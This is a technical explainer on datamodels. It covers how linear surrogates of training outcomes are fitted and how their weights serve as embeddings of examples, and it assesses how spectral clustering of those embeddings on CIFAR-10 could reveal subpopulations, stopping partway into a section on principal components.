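# Datamodel embeddings for finding subpopulations and comparing learning algorithms

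## What is a datamodel, and how does it become an embedding?

A datamodel is a function that predicts how a trained model will behave on one example, given only a list of which training examples the model learned from. Ilyas, Park and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced the idea in *Datamodels* (2022). They fitted such functions to neural networks that classify images and found that a weighted sum, with one weight per training example, predicts the networks' outputs well.

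The weights are useful for more than prediction. They form a vector that describes the example by the training data that the model's prediction for it depends on. A vector that represents an object is called an embedding. Researchers can group examples with similar embeddings, look for the feature a group shares, or compare two ways of training a model by the embeddings they produce.

### Terms

A training set $S$ contains $d$ examples, each an input with its label, such as a photograph with the word "boat". A learning algorithm is the whole procedure that turns a training set into a model. It includes the architecture (how the network's layers fit together), the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the network's parameters), any augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the training images), the initialisation, and the hyperparameters (settings such as the optimiser's step size).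 Several of these involve randomness, so two runs on the same data give different networks.

The target example $x$ is the one whose prediction someone wants to explain, and it may come from the test set or the training set. For any subset $S'$ of the training set, $f(x; S')$ is the result of training a model on $S'$ and evaluating it on $x$. A table of $f(x; S')$ for every subset would fully describe how this prediction depends on the training data, but a training set of $d$ examples has $2^d$ subsets, and each entry requires at least one training run.

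Ilyas and colleagues therefore replace $f$ with a surrogate, a much simpler function that roughly matches it. The surrogate takes no account of what the training images look like. Its only input is the subset indicator vector $\mathbf{1}_{S'}$, a row of $d$ zeros and ones with a one in position $j$ if training example $j$ belongs to the subset. A linear datamodel multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results:

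$$g(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \theta_j \, (\mathbf{1}_{S'})_j$$

The weight $\theta_j$ is the predicted change in the output when training example $j$ joins the training set, whatever else is in it.

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest one. The datamodel predicts the correct-class margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size shows how clear the decision was. A training example with a positive weight therefore helps the classifier get the target right, while one with a negative weight pushes it towards a wrong answer.

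The simpler measure, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, leaves nothing to fit for many images because it never varies. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained were either all right or all wrong on more than 30% of the test images. They also ran a rough check of which measures suit least-squares regression, which works best when outputs are normally distributed. They trained 200 networks on one fixed subset and tested whether each image's outputs met that condition. Correctness, confidence in the correct class and the usual training loss failed for almost every image, while the margin passed.

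*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to prefer margins. In its toy model, the probability of the correct label rises along an S-shaped curve as images related to the target are added to the training set. Near the top of the curve, removing one related image barely changes the probability, but removing many lowers it, so the effects of single images do not add up to the effect of the group. A margin has no upper limit, and the paper shows that in this toy model a closely related margin, the log-odds of the correct label, is exactly linear in the presence of each image.

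### Estimating the weights

The procedure treats the whole of training as a black box and fits a regression to it:

1. Fix a subsampling fraction $\alpha$, the share of the training set that each random subset will hold. One half is a common choice.
2. Draw a random subset of that size and train a model on it from scratch.
3. Record the subset's indicator vector and the model's margin on the target.
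4. Repeat many times, set some of the models aside for checking, and regress the margins on the indicator vectors.

With $m$ trained models, and leaving out the constant $\theta_0$ for brevity, the regression solves

$$\theta = \arg\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(w^\top \mathbf{1}_{S_i} - f(x; S_i)\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The first term is the average squared error of the predictions. The second is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights times a constant $\lambda$. It pushes small weights to exactly zero, which fits the expectation that a prediction does not depend on every training image. Ilyas and colleagues choose $\lambda$ separately for each target by checking the fit on held-out models. On CIFAR-10, datamodels fitted without a penalty on 300,000 networks had a larger error on new subsets than datamodels fitted with a well-chosen penalty on 10,000.

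Each network can produce a margin on any image, so the same networks can be used for all targets. Ilyas and colleagues used one pool of several hundred thousand small networks to fit a datamodel for each of the 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

A target from the training set needs one change. Standard training fits nearly all of its data, with typical training accuracy of 95–100% according to Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. A network whose subset contains the target has therefore probably learned that label directly, and its margin says little about how the other images contribute. For such targets Ilyas and colleagues drop every subset that contains the target:

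$$\theta = \arg\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{x \notin S_i\}\left(w^\top \mathbf{1}_{S_i} - f(x; S_i)\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, this discards about half of the models for that target. The target's own weight is uninformative because its entry in the indicator vector is zero in every remaining subset.

### An example with four training images

Suppose the training set has four images, the target is a photo of a boat, and the regression produced a constant of −1.0 and the weights below.

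| Training image | Weight | Full training set | Both boats removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing boat | 2.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Motor boat | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Seaplane on water | −0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Frog | 0.0 | 1 | 1 |

For the full training set, the predicted margin is −1.0 + 2.0 + 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.0 = 1.7, a correct answer. Without the two boats it is −1.0 − 0.8 + 0.0 = −1.8, so the datamodel predicts that a network trained on the remaining images will get the target wrong. The margin falls by 3.5, the sum of the two boats' weights. Removing any group $R$ of training images lowers the predicted margin by $\sum_{j \in R} \theta_j$, which can be computed without any new training.

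The arithmetic is reliable only to the extent that effects add up. Suppose instead that the two boat pictures are near-duplicates, so that either one is enough. With the other two images in place, the true margin is 1.7 if at least one boat is present and −1.8 if both are gone. If each boat enters a random subset with probability one half, the best linear fit gives each a weight of 1.75. The fit correctly predicts that removing both boats from the full set lowers the margin by 3.5, but it also predicts that removing just one lowers it by 1.75, when in fact the margin would not change.

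### How well linear datamodels predict

Nothing guarantees that training a deep network behaves additively, so the evidence for linear datamodels is experimental. Ilyas and colleagues drew new random subsets of CIFAR-10, trained 100 networks on each, and averaged each test image's margin over those networks to remove the noise of individual runs. The correlation between these averages and the datamodels' predictions was above 0.99.

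That number pools all test images. Some images are much easier than others, so datamodels that always predicted their target's average margin would already do fairly well in a pooled comparison. A more relevant test is whether predictions follow the changes in a single target's margin as the training set varies. Ilyas and colleagues plot three randomly chosen targets separately, and the linear relation is visible in those plots too.

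Targeted removals are a harder test because the resulting training sets are almost complete but lack a deliberately chosen group of images, unlike any set used in the regression. Ilyas and colleagues ran this test on 300 CIFAR-10 test images and 100 from Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a dataset of satellite photographs labelled by land use. For each target, they removed groups of training images, from 10 up to 1,280 on CIFAR-10, and retrained 20 networks on the rest. They chose the groups using the most positive datamodel weights, the most negative weights, and three alternative measures of relevance. Predicted and actual changes in margin correlated at 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on FMoW. Because the outcome is a change in margin, differences in average difficulty between targets no longer inflate the correlation, although the wide range of group sizes probably still does.

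In a further check on CIFAR-10, removing up to 2,560 training images with a weight of zero had a negligible effect, as the datamodels predicted. In another, removing up to 10,240 highly weighted images, a fifth of the training set, produced effects that scattered more widely around the predictions but remained highly correlated with them. The slides for *Datamodels*, a conference talk by Ilyas, Park and colleagues, show that much smaller removals can also matter. Removing nine training images changed the prediction for one picture from "boat", at 71% confidence, to "airplane". For roughly a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 100 well-chosen training images is enough to cause an error.

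Saunshi and colleagues tested linearity by another route, which does not involve fitting a datamodel at all. Their method trains pairs of networks on overlapping random subsets and measures how the average product of the two outputs changes with the overlap. If $\rho$ runs from 0 (two independent subsets) to 1 (identical subsets), that average has the form

$$h(\rho) = B_0 + B_1\rho + B_2\rho^2 + \dots$$

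where $B_0$ is the square of the average output, $B_1$ comes from the separate effects of single training examples, $B_2$ from interactions between pairs, and so on. The best linear datamodel captures $B_0$ and $B_1$, and everything from $B_2$ upwards is its error. Fitting a low-degree polynomial to a few measured values of $h$ is therefore enough to estimate the error.

For almost half of 1,000 test examples, the estimated error was below a tenth of the total. The fit was much worse for examples close to the decision boundary, where the average margin is near zero. Part of this pattern may be arithmetic. Because the total includes $B_0$, a target with a large average margin gets a small relative error even if the linear terms explain little of the variation around that average. The result broadly supports Ilyas and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence about variation within a single target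 than it first appears. It is still only partly understood why a linear function works as well as it does. Saunshi and colleagues argue that outputs on test data should change little between two training sets with much in common, and they use that stability to bound the error of a linear fit.

### From weights to an embedding

Ilyas and colleagues propose treating $\theta$, which so far has been the parameters of a predictor, as a description of the target. The datamodel embedding of an example is its weight vector, with one coordinate per training example. In the case above, the boat photograph has the embedding (2.0, 1.5, −0.8, 0.0).

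*MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) stacks the embeddings of many targets into a datamodel matrix, with one row per target and one column per training example. For the CIFAR-10 test set, the matrix has 10,000 rows and 50,000 columns.

Each column has the same meaning in every row. Coordinate 17 is the weight of training image 17, whether the target is a boat or a frog, and it keeps that meaning if the learning algorithm changes, as long as the training set stays fixed. Datamodel embeddings from different algorithms can therefore be compared without first matching their coordinates. The more usual embedding in deep learning is the penultimate-layer representation, the vector of activations just before a network's final classification layer. Unit 17 in one network has no natural counterpart in another, and Ilyas and colleagues point out that researchers still disagree on how to match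 the representations of even two networks with the same architecture. Shah and colleagues add that datamodel embeddings work even for models with no internal representation to compare, such as decision trees.

Because the embeddings share coordinates, we can compare them by distance and angle. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If a second boat photograph has the embedding (1.6, 1.8, −0.5, 0.0), its cosine with the first is about 0.98. A frog photograph with the embedding (0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 1.2) has a cosine of exactly 0 with both boats, because it depends on none of the training images they depend on. On real data the regression also returns some small spurious weights, so unrelated targets should be nearly orthogonal, not exactly. Ilyas and colleagues present this as the intuition behind the embedding. Two pictures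 are similar in this sense when they depend on the same training data with the same signs, even if they don't look alike to a person.

The embedding describes a class of models rather than any single network. Each weight summarises a very large number of training runs with different random subsets and seeds. Ilyas and colleagues chose this deliberately, because networks that differ only in their seed can reach similar accuracy and still disagree on individual examples. Averaging over runs isolates what the learning algorithm tends to do, but a datamodel therefore cannot explain a quirk of one particular network that is already in use.

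The models in this class are also trained on less data than usual. Networks trained on half of CIFAR-10 reach 89.6% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for the full set. For FMoW, the accuracies are 26.0% and 33.8%. The choice of $\alpha$ also affects the weights because smaller subsets reveal dependence on larger groups of training images.

### Other ways to fill the matrix

Each entry in the datamodel matrix is an attribution score, an estimate of how much one training example affects a model's output on one target. Two older methods also produce a score for each pair of training example and target.

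Influence functions come from robust statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. The method starts from one trained model and asks how its parameters would move if a single training example $z$ counted very slightly more in the training loss. The resulting rate of change in the loss $L$ on a target $x$ has a closed form:

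$$I(z, x) = -\nabla_\theta L(x, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the parameters of the trained model, not the datamodel weights. The gradients $\nabla_\theta L$ measure how the loss on each example responds to the parameters, and the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Without retraining, we can estimate that removing $z$ from a training set of $d$ examples changes the loss on the target by about $-I(z,x)/d$. A positive score means that extra weight on $z$ would raise the loss, so helpful examples have negative scores, the opposite sign from their datamodel weights.

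The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, strictly convex loss, an assumption that deep networks do not satisfy. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a logistic regression for handwritten digits. They removed each of the 500 most influential training points in turn, retrained, and found that the formula's predictions closely matched the actual changes. Ilyas and colleagues had less success with deep image networks, where the highest-scoring training images often looked little like the target. However, they applied the formula only to the last layer. Feldman and Zhang found that retraining just the last layer gives much worse influence estimates than retraining the whole network, so the poor results with deep networks are stronger evidence against that shortcut than against influence functions in general.

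Feldman and Zhang define influence through retraining. The influence of training example $j$ on a target is the probability that a model trained on the full set gets the target right, minus the same probability without $j$. Measuring this directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. They train on random subsets instead, each with 70% of the data, and take a difference of means: the share of models that get the target right among those trained with $j$, minus the share among those trained without it. Every model then contributes to the estimate for every training example. With $t$ models and $p$ the smaller of the included and excluded shares, the expected squared error is at most

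$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}$$

For the 4,000 models trained on CIFAR-100, this bound limits the typical error to about 0.035 on a probability scale. It applies to influence averaged over subsets containing 70% of the training data, which approximates influence in the full training set.

A difference of means looks unlike a regression, but the two nearly coincide. Ilyas and colleagues prove a lemma for $\alpha = 0.5$ with correctness as the output. Code each training example as +1 if present and −1 if absent, and let $w_{\text{OLS}}$ be the weights from ordinary least squares, that is, regression with no penalty. Let $w_{\text{infl}}$ be Feldman and Zhang's estimates from the same subsets. As the number of models grows without limit,

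$$\left\lVert \left(1 + \tfrac{2}{d}\right) w_{\text{OLS}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\, w_{\text{infl}} \right\rVert_2 \to 0$$

The factor of one half appears because −1 and +1 are two units apart, and $2/d$ is negligible when the training set is large. So the difference of means is, up to scale, a least-squares datamodel of correctness.

Saunshi and colleagues extend the link between datamodel weights and average influences to any subsampling fraction and any output, assuming that each training example enters a subset independently. With presence coded as 0 or 1, the best least-squares weight for an example is then exactly its average influence. They also show that the L1 penalty moves each weight towards zero by $\lambda / (2\alpha(1-\alpha))$ and sets any weight smaller than that to zero. The sparse embeddings of Ilyas and colleagues are therefore average influences with the small ones set to zero.

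With a finite number of models, the choice of estimator still makes a large difference. Ilyas and colleagues compared several estimators on CIFAR-10 by measuring the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over the test set.

| Estimator | Models | Output | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 25,000 | Correctness | 0.028 |
| Difference of means | 100,000 | Correctness | 0.053 |
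| Difference of means | 100,000 | Margin | 0.213 |
| L1-regularised regression | 100,000 | Margin | 0.320 |

Replacing correctness with the margin brought the largest gain, and the penalised regression added a further gain about half that size. Even the best figure is far below 0.99. These correlations are averages over separate datamodels, so differences between easy and hard images do not raise them, and random variation between single training runs probably lowers them further. A datamodel predicts the average outcome of many runs on a given training set much better than the outcome of any one run.

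## How does spectral clustering turn the embeddings into subpopulations?

A subpopulation is a group of examples that share a feature, usually one finer than the class label, such as horses photographed from the front. Two test images from the same subpopulation should depend on mostly the same training images, so their datamodel embeddings should be close together. Clustering, which groups nearby embeddings, can therefore find subpopulations. Ilyas and colleagues used spectral clustering, a standard method that works on a graph of pairwise similarities. Some work on influence-based embeddings uses k-means, a simpler method that runs directly on the vectors.

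### The algorithm

Several versions of spectral clustering exist, and von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, sets out the three most common. They follow the same steps:

1. Compute a similarity for every pair of images. Ilyas and colleagues use the radial basis function, $A_{ij} = \exp\left(-\lVert \theta_i - \theta_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)$, where $\theta_i$ is the datamodel embedding of image $i$. It is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls.
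2. Treat the similarities as a weighted graph, with one node per image and an edge of weight $A_{ij}$ between images $i$ and $j$.
3. Add up the edge weights at each node to get its degree, put the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and form the graph Laplacian $L = D - A$. A common normalised version is $L_{\text{sym}} = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$, which corrects for differences in degree.
4. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of the Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues and write them side by side as columns. Row $i$ of the resulting table gives image $i$ a new position in $k$ dimensions.
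5. Run k-means on these positions. K-means starts from $k$ provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

The Laplacian is useful because of an identity. If we give every image a score $f_i$, then

$$f^\top L f = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2$$

The right-hand side is small when strongly linked images have similar scores. It is zero when every image has the same score, so the first eigenvector is constant and carries no information. The next eigenvector gives images different scores while keeping the right-hand side as small as possible, so its scores tend to change where the links are weak.

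In the ideal case, the graph has $k$ pieces with no edges between them. The Laplacian then has exactly $k$ zero eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors are constant within each piece. Real graphs have some weight between groups, but if that weight is small, the eigenvectors stay close to the ideal ones. Von Luxburg advises against clustering with the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix $A$ instead, because its two largest eigenvalues may come from the same group, in which case the chosen eigenvectors miss another group.

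### An example with four test images

Take four test images and four training images. The first two test images depend on the first two training images, and the other two depend on the rest:

| Test image | Embedding |
|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) |
| B | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) |
| C | (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| D | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) |

Let the similarity be $\exp(-\text{squared distance})$. A and B differ by 0.2 in two coordinates, so their squared distance is 0.08 and their similarity is 0.923. The same holds for C and D. Any image from one pair is at squared distance 2 from any image in the other, which gives a similarity of 0.135. With each image's similarity to itself counted as 1, the matrix is

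$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.923 & 0.135 & 0.135 \\ 0.923 & 1 & 0.135 & 0.135 \\ 0.135 & 0.135 & 1 & 0.923 \\ 0.135 & 0.135 & 0.923 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every row adds up to 2.194, so the normalised Laplacian is the identity matrix minus $A/2.194$. Its eigenvectors, before scaling to length one, are:

| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Same score for all images |
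| 0.247 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | Separates the two pairs |
| 0.965 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | Splits A from B |
| 0.965 | (0, 0, 1, −1) | Splits C from D |

The second eigenvalue is $1 - (1 + 0.923 - 0.271)/2.194 = 0.247$. The corresponding split, with scores of (1, 1, −1, −1), cuts only the four weak edges, so the identity above gives a total of 2.17. The total would be 8.47 for scores of (1, −1, 1, −1), which cut both strong edges and two weak ones.

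With $k = 2$, the first two eigenvectors place A and B at (0.5, 0.5) and C and D at (0.5, −0.5), so k-means easily separates the two pairs. Leaving each image's similarity to itself out of the matrix raises the second eigenvalue to 0.453 but doesn't change its eigenvector or the clusters.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Ilyas and colleagues applied the method to the CIFAR-10 test set, one class at a time. They used datamodels fitted using 750,000 networks, each trained on a random 20% of the 50,000 training images. For each class, they computed the similarity between every pair of embeddings and ran *sklearn.cluster.SpectralClustering*, from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, with $k = 100$ clusters. They then selected the clusters whose members were closest on average to the cluster's centre and displayed six random images from each. The main text shows two classes, and an appendix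 shows the other eight.

The displayed clusters look coherent. Ilyas and colleagues write that each seems to correspond to a specific subpopulation with distinctive visual features, and they call the clustering high-quality only in a qualitative sense. They sensibly drew the six images at random, which rules out hand-picking the best-matching members of a cluster.

The clusters themselves, however, were chosen as the tightest few out of 100. These can look coherent even if most of the others are a jumble, and the paper gives no figure for the rest. It also gives no numerical score. CIFAR-10 has no labels finer than its ten classes, so there is no known grouping to compare the clusters with. Almost any reasonable measure of image similarity would put some lookalikes together, and Ilyas and colleagues don't show clusters made from another embedding, such as penultimate-layer representations,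 so a reader cannot tell how much of the coherence comes from the datamodels.

The clusters are probably small. Ilyas and colleagues give $k$ as the number of eigenvectors and do not state the number of clusters separately. By default, scikit-learn uses as many eigenvectors as clusters, so $k = 100$ is probably the number of both. Each class has 1,000 test images, which would leave about ten per cluster on average. The six images shown may therefore be more than half of a typical cluster, and finding ten lookalikes is a modest discovery compared with finding a feature that a third of the class shares.

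Some of the tightest clusters could also consist of near-copies, because test images that depend on the same few duplicated training photographs would have very similar embeddings. Ilyas and colleagues paid crowd workers to compare test images with the training images with the largest datamodel weights. For roughly 10% of the test set, most workers who checked the image judged that it showed the same scene as a training image.

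Clustering each class separately also prevents a cluster from containing both aeroplanes and boats, so this design cannot find a feature that links classes, such as a plain blue background. Ilyas and colleagues retrained networks to check groups that they found with principal component analysis, but they report no such check for these clusters.

### How the subsampling fraction affects the groups

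The choice of 20% matters because the subsampling fraction $\alpha$ affects which training images get any weight at all. Suppose, as Ilyas and colleagues do, that the target is a typical picture of a plane against a blue sky. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, nearly every random subset contains plenty of other planes on blue skies, so every network gets the target right and the margin barely varies. The regression then gives each of those images almost no weight, even though the networks would do worse on the target if all of them were missing. At a lower $\alpha$, some subsets contain very few such planes. The margin drops for networks trained on those subsets, and the regression spreads the effect across the images in the group.

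An unusual image, by contrast, may depend on just a few training images, which a small subset will rarely contain. Much of the variation in its margin then comes from which members of larger groups are missing, so the few important images are hard to identify. A large $\alpha$ works better for such an image.

Because a least-squares weight is an average influence, as Saunshi and colleagues showed, we can make both cases exact. Let $g$ training images be interchangeable, so that the target's margin falls by $\Delta$ only if all of them are missing. One of these images makes a difference only in subsets that lack the other $g - 1$, so its weight is

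$$\theta_j = \Delta\,(1-\alpha)^{g-1}$$

For two near-duplicate boats with $\Delta = 3.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, this gives the weight of 1.75 found earlier. Now suppose instead that the target gains $\Delta$ only if all $g$ images are present. Each one then makes a difference only in subsets that contain the others, and its weight is $\Delta\,\alpha^{g-1}$. With $\Delta = 1$, the weights are:

| Subsampling fraction | Ten interchangeable images | Three images needed together |
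|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.387 | 0.010 |
| 20% | 0.134 | 0.040 |
| 50% | 0.002 | 0.250 |
| 75% | 0.000004 | 0.563 |

At 50%, the L1 penalty would very likely set the weights of the ten interchangeable images to zero, which would remove them from the embedding. Even without the penalty, their weights add up to only 0.02, so the datamodel would predict 2% of the true effect of removing the group. Saunshi and colleagues likewise find simple settings in which adding up individual influences misjudges a group's effect by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size. Real training is less clear-cut than either case because one more image of a plane against a blue sky usually helps a little.

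Ilyas and colleagues also illustrate the point with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a point the label of the training data closest to it. They place training points on a plane and colour each by its datamodel weight for one target. Only points right beside the target have noticeable weight at large $\alpha$, while at small $\alpha$ the weight spreads over a wide neighbourhood and local detail disappears. With a single neighbour, the closest training point in the subset is, on average, the $1/\alpha$-th closest overall, which is the second closest when $\alpha$ is 50% and the tenth when it is 10%.

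The evidence on real images is anecdotal. Ilyas and colleagues show one CIFAR-10 target for which the 10% datamodel finds near-duplicates in the training set that the 50% datamodel misses, as we would expect from the formula for interchangeable images. For other targets, the reverse happens. They also show clusters of horses at 10%, 20%, 50% and 75%, but again only as pictures.

Their numerical test is a simulation with 125 training examples, each with 150 binary features. Each feature had a fixed frequency between 0.1 and 0.5, so the rarest appeared in about 12 examples and the most common in about 62. The label was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. The learning algorithm was linear regression, and because there were more features than examples, they took the smallest regression weights that fitted the data. They drew one million random subsets, refitted the regression on each,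 and used ordinary least squares to compute datamodels for 125 held-out examples. They repeated this for a range of $\alpha$.

For each feature, Ilyas and colleagues removed all the training examples that had it and recorded how the prediction for each held-out example changed. They compared these changes with the sums of the corresponding datamodel weights. The correlation was highest at low $\alpha$ for common features and at high $\alpha$ for rare ones.

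This supports the intuition, but part of the pattern may reflect the size of the training set rather than the kind of group. Removing a feature with frequency 0.5 also removes half of the training set, leaving a set closer in size to the subsets used to fit a low-$\alpha$ datamodel. The learner is also far simpler than a deep network, and the simulation involves no clustering. Ilyas and colleagues treat the role of $\alpha$ as a hypothesis and say that they lack a precise theory of it.

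The subsampling fraction determines which groups of training images show up in the embeddings, while the number of clusters determines how finely spectral clustering divides the test images. If the test and training images have the same mix of subpopulations, a cluster of ten CIFAR-10 test images corresponds to about 50 training images, because the training set is five times as large.

### Kernel width and normalisation

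The similarity function has its own setting, the kernel width $\sigma$. Scikit-learn computes similarity as $\exp(-\gamma \cdot \text{squared distance})$, where $\gamma = 1/(2\sigma^2)$. The default is $\gamma = 1$, which the four-image example also uses. Ilyas and colleagues don't report the $\gamma$ they used, or whether they scaled the embeddings to length one before clustering, as they did before principal component analysis.

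The scale of the embeddings matters because a fixed $\gamma$ suits only a certain range of distances. The following table shows how the four-image example changes when we multiply all the embeddings by the same factor.

| Factor | Similarity within pairs | Similarity across pairs | Second eigenvalue | Third eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.923 | 0.135 | 0.247 | 0.965 |
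| 10 | 0.0003 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.0007 |

Every image looks similar to every other when the embeddings are very short, and every image is nearly isolated when they are very long. In exact arithmetic the second eigenvector still separates the pairs in all three cases, but in the first and last rows the gap between the second and third eigenvalues almost vanishes, so small errors in the embeddings could easily mix the second eigenvector with the others.

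Differences in length between embeddings cause a further problem. Two embeddings of length 0.1 that share no training images have a similarity of 0.98 at $\gamma = 1$, while (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and (1.6, 1.2, 0, 0), which depend on the same training images in the same proportions, have a similarity of only 0.37. Without normalisation, a tight cluster may therefore be just a collection of images with small weights. Scaling every embedding to length one removes this problem, because the squared distance between two embeddings becomes two minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, and so depends only on that angle. However, an image with only weak, noisy weights then counts as much as any other.

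Even with embeddings of length one, the default width is questionable for a class of 1,000 images. If the class has 100 groups of ten images, with the same similarities as in the example, each image's links have a total weight of 8.3 to its own group and 134 to the other 990 images. The eigenvalues that separate groups are then 0.945 and those that split groups internally are 0.9995, a gap of about 0.055, compared with 0.72 in the four-image example. Von Luxburg's account of a graph that links all pairs assumes that distant points have negligible weight, but here the 990 weak links together far outweigh the links within the group.

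A narrower kernel would help. Another option is to link each image only to its nearest neighbours, which von Luxburg recommends as the first choice because it is less vulnerable to bad settings. Her rule of thumb for the kernel width is to set $\sigma$ to about the average distance from a point to one of its near neighbours, roughly the eighth nearest for 1,000 images. She calls such rules very ad hoc and warns that they may not work at all on a given dataset. More than a decade later, Favati, Lotti and colleagues (2019), in *Construction of the similarity matrix for the spectral clustering method*, still called the choice of width potentially critical and compared ways to choose it on artificial and real data.

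### The number of clusters

Spectral clustering has its own heuristic for choosing $k$. In the ideal graph with $k$ separate pieces, only the first $k$ eigenvalues are zero, so the number of eigenvalues before a large jump in the sorted list suggests a value for $k$. In the four-image example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.247, 0.965 and 0.965. The largest jump comes after the second, which correctly suggests two clusters.

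Von Luxburg tests the heuristic on points from four bell-shaped distributions. The jump after the fourth eigenvalue is obvious when the four are well separated, but it shrinks and then disappears as they spread and overlap. *An Automated Spectral Clustering for Multi-scale Data* (2019) adds that the heuristic does not work properly when groups exist at several scales. Photographs within a class probably present both difficulties. Some subpopulations are large and others tiny, and they can overlap, since the same horse can be white, have a rider and stand in a field. Ilyas and colleagues report no eigenvalues and give no reason for choosing 100.

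*Approximate spectral clustering with eigenvector selection and self-tuned k* (2023) points out that the number of eigenvectors need not match the number of clusters. A user could keep 20 eigenvectors and ask for 100 clusters, or the other way round. The k-means result depends on randomly chosen starting centres, so scikit-learn runs k-means ten times by default and keeps the best result.

Repeating the clustering with different values of $k$, kernel widths and random starts would take little compute and would show which images stay together. One could also compare the clusters from datamodels fitted on two separate halves of the pool of networks. Images that always end up together would be better candidates for a real subpopulation than images that shared a cluster only once. Ilyas and colleagues report no such comparison.

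### Scoring clusters against known groups

A stronger test needs data with known subpopulations. *Clustering Retail Products Based on Customer Behaviour*, a paper on grouping shop products, describes the usual scores. *Clustering Retail Products Based on Customer Behaviour* (2024) defines purity by labelling each cluster with its most common true category and counting the share of items that match:

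$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \max_{j} \lvert C_i \cap R_j \rvert$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, $C_i$ are the clusters and $R_j$ are the true categories. Purity tends to be high when clusters far outnumber categories, and it reaches 1 if every item has its own cluster, so a high purity with 100 clusters per class would mean little by itself. Reverse purity swaps the roles of clusters and categories, so it drops when the clustering splits a category. The Rand index is the share of item pairs that the clustering correctly puts together or keeps apart.

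*Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) ran tests of this kind on penultimate-layer representations, using the BREEDS datasets, in which each broad training class consists of known, narrower classes. For one network on three of these datasets, k-means reached a purity of 0.36 to 0.37, and the best hierarchical method did about as well. The worst hierarchical method reached only 0.27 on the same representations, so the choice of clustering algorithm can change the result considerably. No published study appears to have applied this design to datamodel embeddings, but it would suit them. Researchers could train on the broad classes, cluster the embeddings within each, and check whether the clusters match the narrower classes.

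The closest later work, *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (Li, Ju and colleagues, 2023), clusters whole learning tasks instead of single examples to decide which tasks a network should learn together. Its method, inspired by datamodels, trains networks on random sets of five tasks and scores each pair by the average performance on one of the two tasks over all the sets that contain both. Spectral clustering of these scores groups the tasks, and the method then trains one network per group.

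This grouping is supported by a proof and by accuracy gains, both of which the CIFAR-10 clusters lack. Li and colleagues prove that when the tasks fall into well-separated groups, the matrix of scores has a matching block structure and spectral clustering recovers it. They also report better test accuracy than competing methods on molecular data and on community detection, where each task is to predict who belongs to a community in a network. These results do not carry over to the CIFAR-10 clusters, because Li and colleagues' scores measure directly how one task affects another, whereas Ilyas and colleagues measure how similarly two images depend on 50,000 training images.

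Follow-up work on tasks also suggests caution about the clustering method. *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* (2024) constructs an example with three groups whose internal affinities are 7, 20 and 19. Spectral clustering and ordinary k-means both merge the two strong groups, while a method based on convex optimisation keeps all three apart. Image subpopulations may well differ in density in the same way. *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) also uses convex optimisation to group tasks, but the user must still specify the number of clusters.

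## Do the groups reflect what the models rely on?

A group of lookalike photographs may reflect how the networks use their training data, or only what a person notices in the pictures. Retraining the networks without certain training images can help distinguish these possibilities. If the networks' predictions for a group depend on those images, removing them should change the margins for that group in particular. Ilyas and colleagues ran this kind of test on groups they found with principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

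### Principal components of datamodel embeddings

Ilyas and colleagues first scale every embedding to length one, $\hat\theta_i = \theta_i / \lVert \theta_i \rVert$, so that images with large weights do not dominate. In its standard form, PCA then subtracts the average embedding $\bar\theta$ and finds the unit vector along which the embeddings are most spread out:

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \sum_i \left(v^\top (\hat\theta_i - \bar\theta)\right)^2$$

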